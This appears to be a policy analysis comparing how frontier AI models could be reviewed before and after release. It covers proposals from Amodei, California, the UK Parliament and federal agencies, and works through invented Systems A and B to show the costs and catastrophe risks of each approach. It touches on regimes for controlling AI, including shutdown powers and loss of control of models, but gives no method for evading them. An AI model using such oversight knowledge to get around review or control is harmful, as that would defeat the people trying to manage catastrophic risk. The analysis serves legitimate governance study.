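A review before release comes too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements, the first of which would require risk assessments. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess an advanced model before training it and before using it internally.

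Before training there is no model to test, so reviewers must predict the new model's abilities from earlier models, and the prediction may be wrong. But they can inspect the arrangements around it, such as computer security and whether the test environments are really closed. An inspector could have found the mistakes in Anthropic's test environments in advance.

Amodei also wants companies to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the wait would last about 60 to 90 days, that the authorities could extend it, and that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During those 14 days, Anthropic will still use models it has found safe for internal use in security and safety research.

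If a dangerous fault appears on average once in 30 days of use, reviewers have a 37 percent chance of seeing it within 14 days, 86 percent within 60 and 95 percent within 90. For a fault that appears on average once in ten years, the chance is about 2 percent even with 90 days. The review period gives people time to study the model, but they would have to search deliberately for a fault this rare.

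A review can also go out of date. A UK House of Commons committee wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that companies keep updating AI and never release a final version, so a strict rule would mean constant reviews.

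If only an update that raises the risk by at least 10 percent triggers a review, smaller increases can accumulate without one. For example, 20 updates that each raise the risk by 5 percent would bring it to about 2.7 times its original level. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full review would solve this. In the example, the second update would trigger a new review, because the first two updates together raise the risk by just over 10 percent.

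### A reviewer who can refuse

All these steps produce information that a company with a launch date can ignore. A reviewer with the power to refuse a release can act on it, but will also make mistakes.

Suppose an independent reviewer assesses 100 systems, two of which each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing 10,000 people. The reviewer refuses 80 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of acceptable ones. On average, the reviewer will refuse 1.6 dangerous systems and 4.9 acceptable ones, so about three-quarters of the refusals will be mistakes.

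Refusals may still be worth the delays they cause. If each one delays a product worth $500 million a year by three months while the developer fixes the problem, the delays cost about $810 million. Fixing the dangerous systems prevents 160 expected deaths a year, worth $1.6 billion at $10 million per death. But if those systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe instead, the first-year benefit would be only $160 million, far less than the cost of the delays.

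Such a reviewer would be unpopular even when the refusals were worthwhile, because companies can point to the delays, while any disasters it prevented are invisible. Over time, this could push the reviewer towards approving nearly everything. Officials can also refuse too many systems, either for political reasons or because they lack a clear standard. Written grounds for refusal and a right of appeal reduce that danger, but they add to the delay.

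### The case for checking only the safeguards

A mitigation-focused review has the great advantage that a regulator can enforce it. An inspector can check whether a filter was running on a given day and fine the company if it wasn't. By contrast, if a company reports a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000, there will probably be no catastrophe for decades, so it would be very hard to prove the company wrong.

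People can also agree on safeguards while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is. An expert who puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another who puts it at 1 in a million might both want better protection against the theft of a model's weights. If they had to agree on a probability first, they might never get to discussing that protection.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. This is a good reason to spend effort on safeguards. But he also says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and checking safeguards alone wouldn't show whether the remaining risk was that small. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts his claim that the risks can be very small without arguing for it.

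A developer facing a review of safeguards knows what it must do to get approval. In a broader review, a cautious official might block a useful product because of a far-fetched scenario. Most AI products don't need a broader review. A British minister told Parliament in April 2026 that the government thinks the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A medical regulator, for example, knows more about the dangers of a diagnostic tool than a general AI reviewer would.

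Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. If a medical model would save 1,200 people a year, a broader review that takes three months longer would lead to 300 deaths. If the review is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 people, it would have to lower the chance of that catastrophe by 3 percentage points to offset those deaths. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million, a reduction of 3 in 100,000 would be enough. Delay is therefore a strong argument against a broader review for most products and for moderate disasters, but a weak one for the largest disasters.

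A hybrid review can keep many of these advantages. The reviewers estimate the inherent risk, use it to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and then check the safeguards. The developer still has a clear duty that an inspector can enforce, such as stopping 99 percent of attacks. Experts don't have to agree on a single probability. If they put the inherent risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the safeguards must remove between 90 and 99 percent of the risk, and a cautious regulator can require 99 percent. Only systems that could credibly cause a catastrophe need the extra step, so most reviews stay quick.

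Two of the objections still apply. The estimate may be wrong, and it may take decades to find out. Reviewers will also sometimes conclude that no available safeguard is strong enough, and the developer may well call that a speculative veto. A mitigation-focused review can avoid this dispute, but only because its reviewers don't have to decide whether the best available safeguards are good enough.

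### California's recommendations

California's law leaves large developers to write their own safety plans. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including outside evaluators and a way to shut models down. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with similar measures, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

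California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November. Under its main change, the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. Licensed organisations would turn the standards into tests, keep assessing the models and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or expertise.

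These measures would give California earlier, repeated and more independent reviews. Whether the reviewers would consider the remaining risk depends on how the state writes the standards. If a standard requires filtering dangerous requests, even a very well-qualified auditor would focus on that mitigation rather than on the remaining risk.

The state could also order an immediate shutdown, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, and the developer could challenge the order in court. This power would do little about a system like B, because a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe could be unacceptable for years without ever producing evidence that a catastrophe was imminent.

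According to CalMatters, developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A report on a three-day attack like the one on Hugging Face could then arrive before the attack ended, if the developer noticed it on the first day. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that use.

The recommendations are not binding and cover only catastrophic risk. Some of the advisers who wrote them argue that once auditors learn to test for catastrophes, it will be easier to test for other harms. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His promise does not include the standards or the independent testing, which would do more to change what a review considers.

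Illinois and New York already have laws similar to California's. An auditor who checks a company against its own plan can catch broken promises. But if the plan doesn't specify how much risk may remain, the company could pass the audit with a system like B.

A group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends California's existing approach in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The group says that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The current law lets companies design their own precautions while the government checks their claims and collects evidence for better rules. The group wants California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development.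 One of the group's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Collecting evidence is a good way to learn about failures that happen often. Incident reports could give plenty of warning if a hundred near misses came before a catastrophe. But if there were no near misses, legislators waiting for such reports would not have acted by the time the catastrophe happened.

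### Proposals in Britain

British regulators can't test an AI system before its release or prevent the release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The AI Security Institute tests models, but only when developers agree. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in this system. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

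The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to set those limits and a new regulator to enforce them. The Institute would supply technical evidence. The Society for Computers & Law explains that the regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or forbid a release. The committee had heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

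This comes closest to an outcome-focused review with the power to refuse. It would also let British ministers set a cumulative limit, since they could consider all developers together. But the committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market but couldn't stop its training in California, and it could do very little about published weights that people had already copied.

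A new regulator also needs expertise. The human rights committee has a similar plan for a single AI body, and Ludlam and colleagues, who are lawyers, warn that it might apply one standard everywhere and lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare. That is less of a problem for a body that deals only with catastrophes, though it would still need experts in both biology and hacking.

The government has so far put more emphasis on international agreement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for four guardrails, including checks by independent experts on how developers manage risks. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. For now, Burnham is asking companies to cooperate with the Institute voluntarily.

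### Proposals in Washington

The federal testing scheme for hacking has no outside assessors. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, which would limit the extra time and cost. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

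The centres would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and the National Security Agency, which runs the tests, is part of that department. The centres might well find errors in the tests, but these are tests of hacking, so the scheme would not cover biological dangers however good the assessors were.

Amodei's proposed law would go much further. According to Mynavi News, the government or accredited outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. They could also block a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. The law would combine an outcome question with a mitigation question. thezvi supports the audits but asks what would give them force.

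| Proposal | Review before release | Later reviews | Power to stop a model | Limit on remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | From training onwards | Continuous | In an emergency | Depends on the state's standards |
| *Guardrails for growth* | From training onwards | After material changes | Before or after release | Ministers would set it |
| Amodei's principles | Before training and internal use | When a new stage begins | During training, internal use or release | Risk must not be "unacceptable" |

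Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could try to pass a law, though the White House might oppose it. Some legislators think no review would be enough. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. A ban would remove the need to estimate the remaining risk of such a system, but someone would still have to decide, preferably before training, which systems are superintelligent.

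### Systems A and B under three scopes

Systems A and B illustrate these choices. Without safeguards, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 for System A and 1 in 100 for System B. Safeguards remove 90 percent of the risk in each case. The regulator accepts a remaining risk of at most 1 in 10,000. The times are invented.

| | Narrow: safeguards only | Broad: full risk estimate for every system | Hybrid: short estimate first |
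|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Passes in 2 weeks | Passes in 6 months | Passes in 4 weeks |
| System B | Passes in 2 weeks | Fails after 6 months | Goes to a full review, with a target of 99% for its safeguards |

The narrow review is quick, and both systems pass it. If 300 systems like B passed this way, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 26 percent.

The broad review stops System B, but it also delays System A by six months. If System A is worth $500 million a year, the delay costs $250 million, while the system's expected harm after safeguards is only $1 million a year. The long analysis also may not settle whether System B should pass. If the experts' estimate of its remaining risk could be ten times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and System B would just pass at the low end. System A would pass anywhere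 in its own range.

In the hybrid review, the reviewers spend two weeks on the inherent risk and find that System A is at the limit even without safeguards, so an ordinary check of its safeguards is enough. System B needs safeguards that remove 99 percent of its risk. Its developer might achieve this by adding a second filter or by offering the most dangerous functions only to vetted customers. If neither works, the regulator refuses the release.

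The hybrid review depends heavily on the short estimate made in the first two weeks. If the reviewers mistake a system like B for one like A, they will check its safeguards, find them in order and release it, just as in the narrow review. If they make that mistake one time in ten, 30 of 300 systems like B will get through, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe from those 30 will be about 3 percent. A regulator could lower that figure by having a second team repeat the estimate. This would add almost no time if both teams worked simultaneously, or two weeks per review if they worked one after the other.
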